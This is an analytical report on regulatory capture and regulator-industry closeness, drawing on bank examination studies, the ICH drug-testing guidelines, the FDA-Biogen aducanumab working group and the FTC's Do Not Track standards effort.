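The gap between state and federal ratings grew when the local economy was weak. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a one-standard-deviation rise in a state's unemployment rate widened the gap by about 50%, and a one-standard-deviation fall in house price growth widened it by about 20%. State examiners seem to have gone easier on banks when a tough rating might have reduced local jobs and lending. In the detection-and-action model, this leniency is a fall in *e*, the willingness to act on a known problem.

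Weaker skills also played a part. States that spent more of their budget on training, and those with a larger share of experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard. Skills mainly affect *p*, the chance of seeing the problem at all. An untrained examiner may give a bank a good rating because they missed a problem, without being sympathetic to the bank.

State departments also charge banks fees in proportion to their size, while the Fed and the FDIC do not charge for these examinations. The gap was about 30% wider for a bank one standard deviation larger than average. In 2012 Agarwal and colleagues saw this as suggestive evidence of capture, but by the 2013 draft they had concluded that it proved little, since large banks also employ more local people and are harder to understand. Measures of corruption in state government did not explain the gap either.

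Evidence from bank regulation suggests that the "revolving door", the movement of officials into jobs at the firms they used to oversee, does not make examiners lenient, even though an examiner who hopes to work for a bank has a reason to go easy on it. In a comparison based on career histories from a networking website, states whose examiners more often moved into finance were tougher. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more people both joined and left regulators during periods of intense enforcement. That pattern does not fit a trade of leniency for jobs, but is consistent with what the paper calls "regulatory schooling", in which officials become valuable to banks because they know demanding rules well.

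State regulators objected to some of the data and to the researchers themselves, because two of the four worked for the Fed and the findings favored its examiners. The complaint appears in an article on one author's website, *Sumit Agarwal*. The same concern applies to the distance study, whose four authors all work in the Federal Reserve System, and to the study of failing banks, two of whose three authors do. The ratings are confidential, so few outsiders can check the results. But bank failures and insurance losses are public, and they point in the same direction as the ratings.

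This research supports a narrower claim than "closeness makes officials soft". State and federal examiners have different mandates, funding and training, and both visit banks in person. None of the studies measured how long examiners had known a bank or how friendly they were with it. The 2013 draft found more leniency in states with fewer experienced examiners, the opposite of what one would expect if years in the job made examiners more lenient. But that finding doesn't test closeness to a particular bank, because an examiner can work for 20 years without ever spending more than a month at one.

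### The culture of the New York Fed

Resident teams at the largest banks are the best place to look for cultural capture, but the evidence about them comes from interviews. In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review why its supervisors had not done more before the crisis. Employees described a culture of deference to the banks. They also said people were afraid to speak up and that making decisions by consensus tended to weaken their findings.

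Beim relied on what staff remembered after a disaster, and he had no comparison group of supervisors who had worked at a distance. Some of what the staff described also had little to do with the banks, since an examiner who is afraid to contradict a superior will keep quiet no matter how rarely they visit a bank. His review is still valuable because it describes an examiner who noticed a problem and did not press it, which ratings cannot show. The Bank of England's dealer had kept silent in much the same way, without having an office inside any bank.

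### Relational distance across agencies

Bank ratings come from one industry, but Grabosky and Braithwaite (1986), in *Of Manners Gentle*, looked for a pattern across Australia's regulators. They approached 101 agencies that could prosecute businesses, or whose ministers could, and interviewed senior officials at 96 of them. The agencies covered areas such as mine safety, pollution, food, consumer protection and bank soundness. Both researchers attended every interview in 1984, usually for two or three hours, and coded the answers themselves. They also collected figures on convictions and other formal penalties.

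The agencies generally used litigation as a last resort. A third had not prosecuted anyone in the previous three years, although most had powers of entry and search that, according to the study, the police would envy. Agencies were especially gentle with big business, and very few had an explicit policy for limiting the risk of capture.

The sociologist Donald Black's relational-distance hypothesis, developed for law in general, predicts that officials will use formal penalties less against people they know well. Consistent with this, Grabosky and Braithwaite found that agencies that dealt often with the same few firms in a single industry used formal penalties less than agencies that oversaw many different kinds of firm.

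This sample is broader than those in the bank studies, but the design is weaker because agencies were not randomly assigned to industries. Low conviction counts are ambiguous here too, since a mine inspector who knows every manager may get a hazard fixed with a phone call. The interviews were with senior officials, who may describe their inspectors' work as they would like it to be.

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) studied capture among individual inspectors of Australian nursing homes. It distinguished three forms of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems that homes face in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness. The three were only weakly related. An inspector could, for example, sympathise with a struggling home and still insist that it meet the standard. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on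 the situation than on an inspector's lasting character.

The two findings are compatible. Agencies close to their industries may punish less because of their caseload, their policies and the alternatives to punishment, even if their inspectors have not sided with the industry. For a working group, the nursing-home study is a reason not to judge officials by how friendly they seem. The agency-level result deserves more weight on how often formal enforcement will follow than on whether the public is worse protected.

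### Does rotating staff help?

Bank examiners differ in how tough they are, which strengthens the case for rotating staff, as the Bank of England decided to do after the currency scandal. Beyhaghi and colleagues used each examiner's toughness on all other companies to predict how he or she would rate a given company. An examiner whose ratings of the other companies were one grade tougher than the model predicted also rated the given company about a quarter of a grade tougher, even after the researchers allowed for the company and the year. The toughest examiners did not systematically get the weakest companies.

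A bank that keeps the same lenient examiner for ten years gets ten years of lenient ratings. Rotation spreads lenient and tough examiners around, so that no bank has only one kind for long. It does not make the average examiner tougher, and it cannot correct for leniency or toughness that all examiners share at a given time. At their most lenient, during the financial crisis, average ratings were 0.28 grades more lenient than the model predicted, and in 2014 they were 0.08 grades tougher. That swing of 0.36 grades is much larger than any effect of distance, although part of it may come from the model's assumption that the link between accounts and ratings is the same every year.

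Rotation between agencies can weaken supervision. Before the 1994 law, federal and state examiners both visited many state-chartered banks every year. Agarwal and colleagues compared these banks with similar national banks and savings institutions for two years before and after the alternation began. The state-chartered banks' ratings became more favourable, and they reported fewer bad loans. A tough examiner who came every other year was less effective than one who came every year. The predictable schedule also let banks prepare, and their reported bad loans and profits began to change in the two quarters before a federal visit.

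The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, raised the issue of rotating case managers with the FDIC in a 2024 finding and again in a 2026 letter. Case managers coordinate the supervision of particular banks, so they are among the officials most likely to build long relationships with those banks.

Each move loses knowledge of the firm, which is the usual objection, and an AI safety institute that moved its testers between labs would have the same problem. The distance study suggests that the loss may be modest. Ratings departed further from the public figures when the examiner was nearby, even among companies that had changed examiners, so some of the advantage seems to come from proximity rather than long acquaintance. Regulators should therefore lose less information when they hand a bank to a new examiner in the same office than when they hand it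 to one in another city.

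## Drug regulators and drug companies writing testing rules together

Unlike bank examiners, who apply rules that other people wrote, drug regulators write many of their testing rules jointly with the companies that must follow them. They do this through a body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Its guidelines describe how a company should gather evidence before it seeks approval for a new medicine, such as how long to dose laboratory animals or how to run a trial on people. ICH (2021) counted nearly 70 of these guidelines in a publication for its thirtieth anniversary.

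Six parties founded ICH in 1990: the European Commission, Japan's health ministry, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the trade associations of research-based drug companies in the same three regions. Its expert working groups write rules for medicines in general and do not discuss one company's application, unlike the group the FDA later formed with Biogen over a single Alzheimer's drug.

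### Why regulators wanted the companies there

By 1990 the European Commission had nearly finished aligning drug rules among its own member states and wanted to do the same with Japan and the United States. It proposed its own method, in which officials worked closely with industry associations. According to *The Role of Domestic Administrative Law in the Accountability of Transnational Regulatory* (Berman, 2011), this method was attractive because companies did about 95% of the research, were several years ahead of officials on new science, and knew best which differences between national rules got in their way.

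Until the mid-1980s, the FDA was reluctant to work with foreign regulators or with industry. It changed its mind partly because it feared that American drug companies would become less competitive and that it would lose its own leading position, and partly because critics blamed it for a "drug lag", the late arrival of new medicines in the US. As a safeguard, FDA regulations let staff join a private standards body only if the work is not designed for the economic benefit of any company or group and any interested person can submit views without paying.

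Under the original arrangement, regulators and industry had equal numbers of seats and decided by consensus, and an international federation of drug makers ran the secretariat.

### Nine months instead of six or twelve

Before people take a medicine for years, the company gives it to animals for months and examines them for damage. Regulators expect one such study in a rodent, usually the rat, and one in a non-rodent, usually the dog. The first ICH conference, in 1991, revealed that regulators already agreed on six months for rodents. For non-rodents, European law accepted six months while the FDA generally expected 12, so companies that wanted to sell in both markets had to run two partly duplicate studies.

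The regulators in each region looked for cases that could show whether a 12-month study found anything a six-month study missed, and together they reviewed 16. ICH's *Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1998), the guideline known as S4, summarises the results. In some cases the second six months added nothing. In others the regulators could not agree whether the two studies were similar enough to compare. In a third group, findings had appeared by 12 months but not by six, and the regulators concluded that a nine-month study "would, or could" have detected them. They never agreed on whether these findings mattered for patients, but they settled on a nine-month study.

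S4 cites no nine-month studies, so the conclusion was an inference from studies of other lengths. If late damage first appeared evenly across months seven to twelve, a nine-month study would miss half of it. The regulators evidently thought most of it would appear by then, but the guideline omits the case data outsiders would need to check this.

Nine months of testing was looser than the 12 months of earlier American practice, but longer than the six that European law still accepted. A company that ran one nine-month study for all three regions therefore gave European regulators three months more data than they required. It also dosed animals for nine months in total instead of 18, and used fewer of them.

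The FDA took comments on the draft for nine weeks, received none, and left the text unchanged, according to its *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guidance on the Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing* (1999). The same notice lists cases in which a 12-month test might still be more appropriate, including the first drug to act on a new biological target and drugs for long-term use that the FDA would approve on short trials and indirect measures of benefit, as with some AIDS treatments. People know least about the long-term effects of such drugs, so the FDA kept the longer test where it was probably most useful. It could do so because ICH guidelines are not legally binding.

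The information that settled S4 came mainly from regulators comparing cases with each other. Companies could explain what the duplicate studies cost them, but they did not take part in the review of the 16 cases. The three regulators might have reached the same number without the companies' involvement.

### Did harmonisation loosen safety testing?

In *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development* (2002), the sociologists Abraham and Reed examined ICH's toxicology work during the 1990s, drawing on publicly funded empirical research in several countries. Regulators and companies had claimed that harmonisation maintained safety and brought patients innovative drugs. Abraham and Reed concluded that the science did not support these claims. In their view, patients had lost out, and regulators and large companies had used talk of innovation and progress to justify a "lowering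 and loosening" of toxicology standards.

*Pharmaceuticals, the state and the global harmonisation process* (Abraham, 2004) argued that drug regulation had largely become the work of a "competition state", which puts its industry's position in world markets first. *Drug Trials and Evidence Bases in International Regulatory Context* (Abraham, 2007) extended the criticism to clinical trials, arguing that the international standards for good evidence are not themselves based on robust evidence.

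S4 supports part of this. Nine months is the midpoint between the two earlier practices, and the regulators chose it without agreeing on what the late findings meant. But S4 contains no stronger scientific case for 12 months. Settling the dispute would require counting the harms to patients that a 12-month study would have predicted and a nine-month study would not, and weighing them against any benefit from cheaper and faster development. That benefit depends on how many new drugs improve on the old ones, the point on which Abraham and Reed were most sceptical.

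Regulators and companies do not seem to have answered the paper point by point. Their general defence is that harmonisation ends wasteful duplication without weakening protection, which is ICH's stated aim in S4. At a workshop summarised in the Institute of Medicine's *International Regulatory Harmonization Amid Globalization of Drug Development* (2013), a speaker named Ward credited ICH's success to including both regulators and industry, and to keeping its membership small and similar in technical ability. This explains why ICH reaches agreement, but does not show that the agreements are safe. The FDA's list of exceptions to S4 is a better answer, at least for that guideline.

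A different complaint is that the standards are too demanding. In *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting* (2017), Berman pointed out that regulators also apply ICH guidelines to generic drugs, which are copies of existing medicines. She reported that experts consider this scientifically unjustified and that it burdens poorer companies. Non-commercial developers of drugs for neglected tropical diseases must also follow the guidelines, and Berman argued that this has reduced the development of such drugs.

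Both complaints fit Stigler's prediction that established companies will seek rules that are cheap for them and expensive for their rivals. But they do not prove capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, which requires intent. ICH wrote its guidelines for new medicines, and others extended them to generics. Berman allows that the harm to neglected-disease research may be unintentional. The FDA also cared about the competitiveness of American companies before it joined, so it cannot have acquired that aim in the working groups.

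The detection-and-action model used for the currency dealers and bank examiners does not capture this kind of influence. A regulator may find and punish every breach yet still protect people less if the group has changed what counts as a breach. Abraham and Reed criticize the standard, so a regulator could not rebut them by pointing to its record of refusing or approving drugs.

### Separating drafting from deciding

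ICH reduced industry's formal role in two stages. In July 2012 its members agreed that only regulators would chair working groups, and that the American, European and Japanese regulators could start work on a topic without industry's support if they all agreed (Gaffney 2012, *ICH to Minimize Role of Industry in Harmonization Process*). The equivalent body for medical devices went further and re-formed with only regulators as members.

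On 23 October 2015 ICH became a non-profit association under Swiss law. Lindström-Gommers, chair of the Assembly in which all members sit, described the new rules in *ICH Reform* (2016). The reform was meant to distinguish the regulators' decisions from industry's role, publish more, admit more countries and reduce ICH's dependence on industry money by charging all members fees.

The Assembly decides by consensus and votes only if consensus fails. Each member then has one vote, but only regulators may vote on adopting, amending or withdrawing a guideline. Industry members can vote on some other matters but may face further limits, because Lindström-Gommers gave the vote on guidelines only as an example. The Assembly also admits members and changes the association's articles. The chair and vice-chair must come from the regulators.

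Lindstrom, Bonelli and Szepessy (2020), in *Introduction to the ICH guideline development process*, set out who acts at each step:

| Step | What happens | Who signs off or decides |
|---|---|---|
| Topic selection | The Assembly chooses among proposals once a year | All members by consensus; regulators alone in a vote |
| 1 | The working group drafts a text | Topic leaders, including industry's |
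| 2a | The Assembly endorses the text | All members, including industry |
| 2b | Regulators endorse it as a draft guideline | Regulators |
| 3 | Each region consults the public, and the group revises the draft | Regulators' topic leaders |
| 4 | Regulators adopt the guideline | Regulators |
| 5 | Each regulator puts it into practice | Regulators, each in its own region |

Companies therefore help draft the rules, and regulators make the final decision. This prevents a company from vetoing a rule at the end, but does much less to limit companies' influence at the start. Working groups are supposed to decide by consensus, so an official who wants a stricter test must first try to persuade the companies' experts. The three founding trade associations also have permanent seats on the Management Committee, which recommends topics. The European association, EFPIA, has experts in more than 30 groups.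 The generic drug makers joined after the reform, but in 2016 they had no permanent seat on the committee and could only stand for one of up to two elected industry places.

The regulators who adopt an ICH guideline belong to the same agencies that spent years negotiating it, so they will probably be reluctant to reopen it. The FDA has a separate internal clearance process for ICH guidelines, partly because a long delay in one country holds up the others. Berman thought ICH's early consultation made reluctance to reopen a guideline less of a problem, because people can comment before the text is final. But that opportunity may go unused, as it did in the S4 consultation, which received no comments.

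A stricter design would bar companies from drafting. The EU did this when it appointed independent experts to write its code of practice for AI models, but with this design companies' knowledge reaches the drafters mainly through meetings and comments.

### Good clinical practice and the missing patients

The recent revision of ICH's best-known guideline, on good clinical practice, shows how the reformed process works. The guideline, E6(R3), covers how to run trials on people. The Assembly chose the topic in June 2019. A working group can have up to 25 members, and the EU usually nominates two of them. In November 2019, an EU committee of national drug authorities and ethics committees reviewed the concept paper, and five member states responded. According to GMP Publishing, a publisher on drug manufacturing rules, the regulators adopted the guideline in January 2025. The process took about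 five and a half years.

Trial participants had no members of their own in the working group that wrote the draft. In June 2020, a year after the topic was chosen, EU officials presented the process at a workshop with the European Medicines Agency's working parties for patients, consumers and health professionals. This was early enough to affect the draft.

ICH's structure makes this likely. Only regulators and global industry associations can become members. Other international organisations can be observers, without a vote or an automatic right to appoint experts. Lindström-Gommers's 2016 list of observers included regulators, a biotechnology trade group and bodies that set quality standards for medicines, but no patient or consumer group. By November 2025 ICH's work included E22, a guideline on studies of patients' preferences, according to GMP Publishing's account of that month's Assembly.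 Companies can learn what patients want from such studies without patients having a say over the rules.

Governments have accepted ICH readily. It had 25 members and 43 observers by June 2026, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). Japan agreed in a trade deal with the EU to treat it as the international standard-setter, The Medicine Maker reported. Public trust is harder to judge. When Berman searched congressional records for her 2011 paper, she found no critical discussion of ICH, although Congress had closely scrutinised the Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards. That could mean lawmakers trusted ICH, or that few had noticed it.

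Berman also found that comments on ICH drafts came overwhelmingly from drug companies and very rarely from patients or consumers, and she recognised the same pattern from purely American rules. Open consultation is therefore not enough to bring patients in. In 2017 she urged international standards bodies to seek out groups that represent the public interest.

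## The FDA and Biogen's working group on an Alzheimer's drug

In June 2019 the FDA went well beyond ICH's work on general rules by agreeing to a working group with one company, Biogen, to reanalyse the trials of one Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab. Biogen had abandoned the drug three months earlier. The FDA approved it in June 2021, although its own statisticians objected and none of its outside advisers had voted to accept the main evidence.

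Staff of the House Oversight Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee spent 18 months investigating. They published their findings in *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) and released internal FDA papers alongside them in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022).

### Identical trials, different results

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. In 2015, Biogen began two large trials of identical design, 301 and 302, to test whether removing the plaques slows patients' decline. In December 2018, with data from about half the patients, an independent committee ran a futility analysis, which estimates whether a trial can still succeed. The committee thought success was unlikely, and Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019.

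Data had kept coming in until then. In the fuller dataset, patients on the high dose in trial 302 declined 0.39 points less on an 18-point scale than those on a placebo. In trial 301, the high-dose patients did slightly worse than the placebo group. The futility analysis had assumed that the drug would work about equally well in both trials.

The FDA's neurology staff came to favour dose as the explanation. Carriers of a gene variant that raises the risk of brain swelling and bleeding had at first received a lower dose. By the time Biogen raised it, trial 301 had enrolled more of its patients than the other trial had, so fewer of its carriers got a full course at the high dose. To test this, analysts compared patients who had received more than eight uninterrupted high doses with similar patients on the placebo. The high-dose patients benefited by a comparable amount in both trials.

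The FDA's statisticians distrusted this kind of evidence. A randomised trial is persuasive because chance alone decides who gets the drug. The patients who completed eight doses without a break were not selected by chance, so they may have been healthier in ways that the matching missed. The statisticians also found that the low dose appeared to help more than the high dose among patients who enrolled in trial 302 after the change of dose.

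### A year of joint analysis

In May 2019 Billy Dunn, who headed the FDA's neurology reviewers, discussed the data with Biogen's research chief, Alfred Sandrock, at a conference in Philadelphia and suggested a formal meeting. At that meeting, on 14 June, the two sides agreed to do further analysis as a "bilateral effort". At its first session, on 2 July, the group set up two calls a week between its leaders and a weekly update for Dunn and a Biogen vice president. The record of the session, which the House committees released, included instructions for members to keep "scientific rigor and equipoise" and to "feel proud to be driving this endeavor forward". The two instructions are in tension, though the endeavour may have meant only the analysis.

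The FDA had listed five possible conclusions:

- The drug did not work.
- Trial 302 proved that it worked, and trial 301 supported this.
- Trial 302 proved that it worked, and the FDA could explain trial 301 well enough to dismiss it.
- The effect on plaques justified accelerated approval, a faster route that needs less proof.
- Biogen had to run another trial.

By October 2019 the FDA's neurology staff were telling Biogen that the evidence pointed to the second or third conclusion, or a mix of the two, and either conclusion meant full approval. A month earlier, the agency's statistical reviewer had told colleagues in his own office that the evidence fell short.

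The statisticians were in the working group at first, but from about October they were no longer invited. The statistical reviewer recalled the neurology staff telling his team that they were not needed, because the work had moved on to how patients responded to different doses. The neurology reviewer said the statisticians had not engaged with the exploratory work and were possibly uncomfortable with it. The statisticians still voiced their reservations at the formal meetings, but on either account the people most likely to object were no longer present for the analysis.

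The House committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year from July 2019. Their breakdown adds up to 118: 45 working-group meetings with Dunn and the vice president, seven without them, and 66 calls and email exchanges among smaller groups. Nobody wrote an official record of those 66. Biogen kept the notes of the working-group meetings and emailed them to the FDA, which did not file all of them before it approved the drug. The FDA could produce no record of at least four meetings.

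These gaps are worse than the sparse minutes at the Bank of England, which an official at least wrote himself. An agency that relies on the company's notes has only the company's account of what the agency's staff said. The number of contacts is still unknown.

### One document for two authors

Before deciding on a difficult drug, the FDA often asks a committee of outside experts for advice. The company and the agency normally send the committee separate briefing documents. In 2019, the FDA's cancer office began combining the two to avoid repetition, and it had done so nine times, in cases with broad agreement. Dunn's office adopted the practice for aducanumab.

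The two sides worked on the text for months, and Biogen saw drafts of the FDA's responses to its arguments. On 9 October 2020, FDA staff asked Biogen to move a paragraph that the agency had written for its own section into Biogen's section, and the final version included the change. In that passage, advisers who thought they were weighing a company's claim against a regulator's response were reading text the FDA had written in both sections.

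A more serious fault was that the format left no place for a third view. Drug Discovery & Development's *Why FDA's approval of aducanumab was unprecedented* describes alternating sections for the applicant's position and the FDA's, but the FDA did not have a single position. The statisticians learned of the joint document only when a draft reached them two or three days before comments were due. Their dissenting review became the last appendix, starting on page 246 of more than 300. A joint publication by an AI safety institute and a lab could have the same problem if the institute's testers disagreed among themselves.

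The document obscured the disagreement but didn't completely hide it. The statisticians' managers had insisted on including a separate review, and the statistical reviewer gave his own presentation to the committee. Without that review and presentation, the advisers might have mistaken the neurology staff's view for the whole agency's.

Under FDA policy, senior officials should have heard about the dispute much earlier. The FDA's Equal Voice manual gives staff formal and informal ways to resolve professional disagreements. But the head of the office responsible for new drugs first heard of this one at about the time the committee's papers were due. By then, the drafters had written the agency's position jointly with the company.

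### The vote and the approval

The 11 advisers met on 6 November 2020 and voted on four questions. The results below come from *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is trial 302 the primary evidence that the drug works, considering all the studies? | 0 | 10 | 1 |
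| Is trial 302 strong evidence on its own? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial support it? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence of an effect on plaques? | 5 | 0 | 6 |

An internal FDA council considered the drug in March and April 2021. Most of its members also thought the evidence insufficient and recommended a third trial. One senior official suggested accelerated approval, which lets the FDA rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as plaque reduction that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The council did not discuss the idea further. Three weeks later the FDA told Biogen that it was considering this route, and on 7 June it approved the drug over the dissent of the head of its statistics office.

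The FDA never asked its outside advisers about accelerated approval. At the advisers' meeting, Dunn had said the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate, and the FDA had written in its 2018 guidance that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence for using it as one. The FDA said it now had results linking plaque removal to slower decline, from aducanumab and two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab.

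Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year and halved the price within months. Several major hospitals, some insurers and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer or cover it. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Sales in 2021 came to $3 million, though Biogen had hoped internally for up to $18 billion a year. According to BioSpace's *Inspector General Questions FDA's Accelerated Approval for Biogen, Sarepta Drugs*, Biogen withdrew the drug in January 2024. It also ended the trial meant to confirm a benefit, for which the FDA had given it until August 2029.

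### The case for the working group

Public Citizen (2020), a consumer group, had complained that the collaboration "dangerously compromised" the independence of the FDA's reviewers. The FDA's medical policy office investigated, reading the available minutes and interviewing six officials from the neurology, statistics and cancer offices. It finished on 30 May 2021, eight days before the approval.

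Its report found no evidence that the contacts before Biogen applied were "anything but appropriate". FDA policy encourages staff to advise companies during development, and the department's inspector general had praised this as a strength in 2003. In this case, an untreatable disease affected millions, two identical trials had given opposite results, and Dunn thought trial 302 might be "a home run". The report acknowledged that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects", but described the extra effort as consistent with the FDA's public health mission. According to the report, the exploratory work was the only way to judge the evidence as a whole, and the five options showed that the staff had not decided the answer in advance.

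The report did fault the FDA for letting the internal dispute run too long and called the joint document "not an appropriate approach in this instance". It recommended that the FDA use such documents only when it has a unified view, and that it keep records of contacts outside formal meetings.

After the House investigation, the FDA repeated its defence. Axios' *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval* (2022) quoted the FDA as saying "it is the agency's job to frequently interact with companies" to get the information it needs for its decisions. Biogen said it "stands by the integrity of the actions we have taken", Rogers reported on the Alzheimer's research site Alzforum. Sandrock had earlier welcomed a formal review of the contacts.

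The House committees objected that the FDA chose to collaborate before anyone had done the analysis needed to understand the results. This objection is weak because the group's purpose was to do that analysis, and one of the listed conclusions was that the drug had failed. The missing records are a stronger objection. Nobody wrote down 66 contacts, so a finding of "no evidence" of impropriety shows little about them.

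### What closeness taught the FDA

The FDA learned that stopping the trials early had not made their data unusable, and it gained a plausible explanation for the conflicting results. Biogen's statisticians were on hand to run new analyses. The FDA could have obtained nearly all of this in other ways. A company must submit its trial data with its application, and the FDA can ask for more analysis, hold formal meetings and audit trial sites, as it did here to check how Biogen had handled the data. The working group mainly let the FDA learn these things sooner, up to a year before Biogen applied. More meetings could not have shown whether the drug would work in another trial.

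Biogen learned how the FDA planned to answer its arguments but kept some of its own doubts to itself. In March 2020 FDA staff signalled that they might approve the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had enrolled only people at an early stage. Biogen's Alzheimer's team worried privately about the lack of evidence for other patients and the risk to the company's credibility, but internal papers recorded "NO plan to push back". Although the FDA already knew whom the trials had enrolled, Biogen's silence deprived officials of a useful warning. The FDA narrowed the label a month after approval, at Biogen's request.

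Dunn had already expressed his enthusiasm at the June 2019 meeting, so the working group cannot have created it, but it may have made it less likely to be challenged. The FDA has also overruled its reviewers where the inspector general described no joint working group. In 2016 the head of its drug centre approved eteplirsen, for a fatal muscle disease, although the review team thought the effect too small. Sympathy for patients with no alternative may explain as much of the aducanumab decision as closeness to the company does.

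In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai reported that their drug lecanemab had slowed patients' decline in a confirmatory trial. The FDA gave lecanemab full approval in 2023 and donanemab in 2024. Both drugs remove plaques. These results make the FDA's choice of surrogate look more reasonable, but they do not prove that aducanumab worked.

### Records, reforms and trust

In July 2021 the FDA's new drugs office proposed training in how to record contacts with companies, guidelines for joint briefing documents and a workshop on handling scientific disagreements. The office was still carrying out its internal review's recommendations in August 2022. That December the FDA said it had begun making changes and was examining the use of joint documents. Congress then ordered the agency to set up a council to keep its use of accelerated approval consistent, and allowed it to require companies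 to start confirmatory trials before approval.

The inspector general found only 13 meetings with Biogen in the approval file. Five were from the year of joint work, for which the House committees had counted more than 40. Files for other drugs also had gaps. Of 152 meetings across 24 drugs, 24% were mentioned only in passing, with no summary or minutes.

Three of the 24 approvals raised wider concerns: aducanumab, eteplirsen and a drug to prevent premature birth. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) stressed that the inspector general had found no malfeasance or systemic problems. The sampling supports that reading, since all three drugs were among the ten that investigators chose because interviewees had raised concerns. None of the 14 chosen at random raised similar concerns.

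The HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA keep better meeting records and set rules on when the new council must advise on a drug. The FDA accepted the first recommendation but rejected the second, arguing that such rules would waste resources and could disqualify council members from hearing appeals. The inspector general closed both recommendations on 18 May 2026, marking the first as implemented and the second as not implemented.

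The FDA has kept up its contact with companies. In September 2023 it proposed new types of formal meeting, and in November 2025 it began a pilot that lets companies get quick clarification after a formal meeting. Formal channels like these should be easier to record than calls between colleagues.

Specialists clearly lost trust in the FDA. Several advisers complained at the November 2020 meeting that the agency's relationship with Biogen was too collegial, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*. Three advisers resigned after the approval, and one called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Medicare's decision suggests that another federal agency did not think FDA approval was reason enough to pay. But doctors and insurers also had to consider the drug's price, risks and weak results, so their refusals do not show how much the working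 group mattered. The refusals also do not show whether the general public trusted the FDA less.

The outside advisers had been the most visible check on the FDA in this case. George Tidmarsh later said, while he was head of the FDA's drug centre, that the agency wanted to stop asking such committees to vote on individual drugs, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. He considered them redundant and thought they made unnecessary work for companies and the agency.

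## The Federal Trade Commission and the Do Not Track standards group

The FDA could approve or refuse aducanumab regardless of what its working group with Biogen concluded. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US regulator for consumer protection, had no comparable power over online advertising when its staff endorsed an idea called Do Not Track in December 2010. The agency then relied on a private standards group to turn the idea into something companies would follow. The group lasted more than seven years but never produced anything that websites had to obey.

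### How the signal works

When somebody opens a news page, the browser usually contacts several companies besides the newspaper. An advertising network may send back an image and a cookie, a small file that lets the network recognise the browser on other sites. Over time, the network can build a record of what that person reads and buys.

The advertising industry already let people refuse ads based on such records, but it stored the refusal in another cookie. MediaPost reported in 2012 that people who care about privacy tend to delete their cookies, which also deletes the refusal. Do Not Track moved the refusal into the browser, which would add a short line to each request saying that the user did not want to be tracked. The signal did not block tracking, so its effect depended on what the recipient chose to do.

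### From a staff report to a standards group

The 2010 staff report concluded that the industry's efforts to police itself had not worked, according to *FTC Backs ‘Do Not Track’ Browser Setting* (Singel, 2010). But the staff did not propose to build a Do Not Track mechanism themselves, and a privacy specialist quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, praised the agency for leaving open the possibility of either legislation or self-regulation. William Kovacic, one of the five commissioners, thought even endorsing the mechanism was premature, according to the agency's testimony to Congress (FTC, 2010).

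The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, took up the work on Do Not Track. The group first met in September 2011, according to its home page, W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group*. Companies with a financial interest had to join W3C and pay dues, while people representing the public interest could apply to become invited experts.

At the group's Brussels meeting in January 2012, FTC chairman Jon Leibowitz explained why he liked this arrangement. According to the minutes, W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Brussels f2f* (2012), he said that the US did not usually start by setting rules for everyone. He added that industry could find solutions quickly, but that these did not always protect consumers best. He preferred an open international process with all sides present.

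### What part the officials took

The FTC's main link to the group was Edward Felten, a computer scientist who was then the agency's chief technologist. In Brussels he was one of six people who took turns writing the minutes. *Digital Privacy*, by the Open Rights Group, a British campaign group that took part, reports that he stayed throughout and that governments' message was "we are watching you". Leibowitz gave a speech and, in W3C's words, "observed part of the meeting". Commissioner Julie Brill gave opening remarks when the group met in Washington that April.

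Felten had tried to limit what people read into his presence, telling the group's mailing list that the FTC did not want or expect the group to "take orders from the FTC" (Felten, 2011). He returned to Princeton University in September 2012 and told the group that he was now a consultant to the agency, which had asked him to keep taking part on its behalf (Felten, 2012). He added that members should assume he was in touch with its staff and leadership.

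His formal status is harder to establish. W3C's list of former participants puts him among the invited experts. Aleecia McDonald, a co-chair, had explained in Brussels that invited experts had one vote each, like member companies, and that observers had none. The list does not show whether he was an invited expert while he worked at the FTC. It has no heading for the FTC, which suggests that the agency was not a member, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits Peter Swire, who co-chaired the group in 2013.

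The FTC therefore took part through one expert who probably had a vote, and its commissioners acted as speakers and outside sponsors. The agency did not convene or chair the group.

### Where the talks broke down

McDonald divided the work into the signal itself, the "bytes on the wire", and what those bytes meant. The first part was easy. By autumn 2012 the major browsers either offered the signal or had promised to, and Inside Privacy (2012) cited Mozilla's figure that 11% of desktop Firefox users had turned it on.

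The second part was a problem from the first day. The group opened the issue *What is the definition of tracking?* (W3C, 2011) on 21 September 2011, the day its first meeting began. Some members thought tracking meant following everything a user did, including on a single site. Others thought it meant following a user from one company's site to another's, which would still let a shop record what its own visitors clicked. Four months later, one of the editors told the Brussels meeting that they were "still unsure what tracking means, but we will get there". The group had closed 17% of its issues by then, but the number of open ones was still growing.

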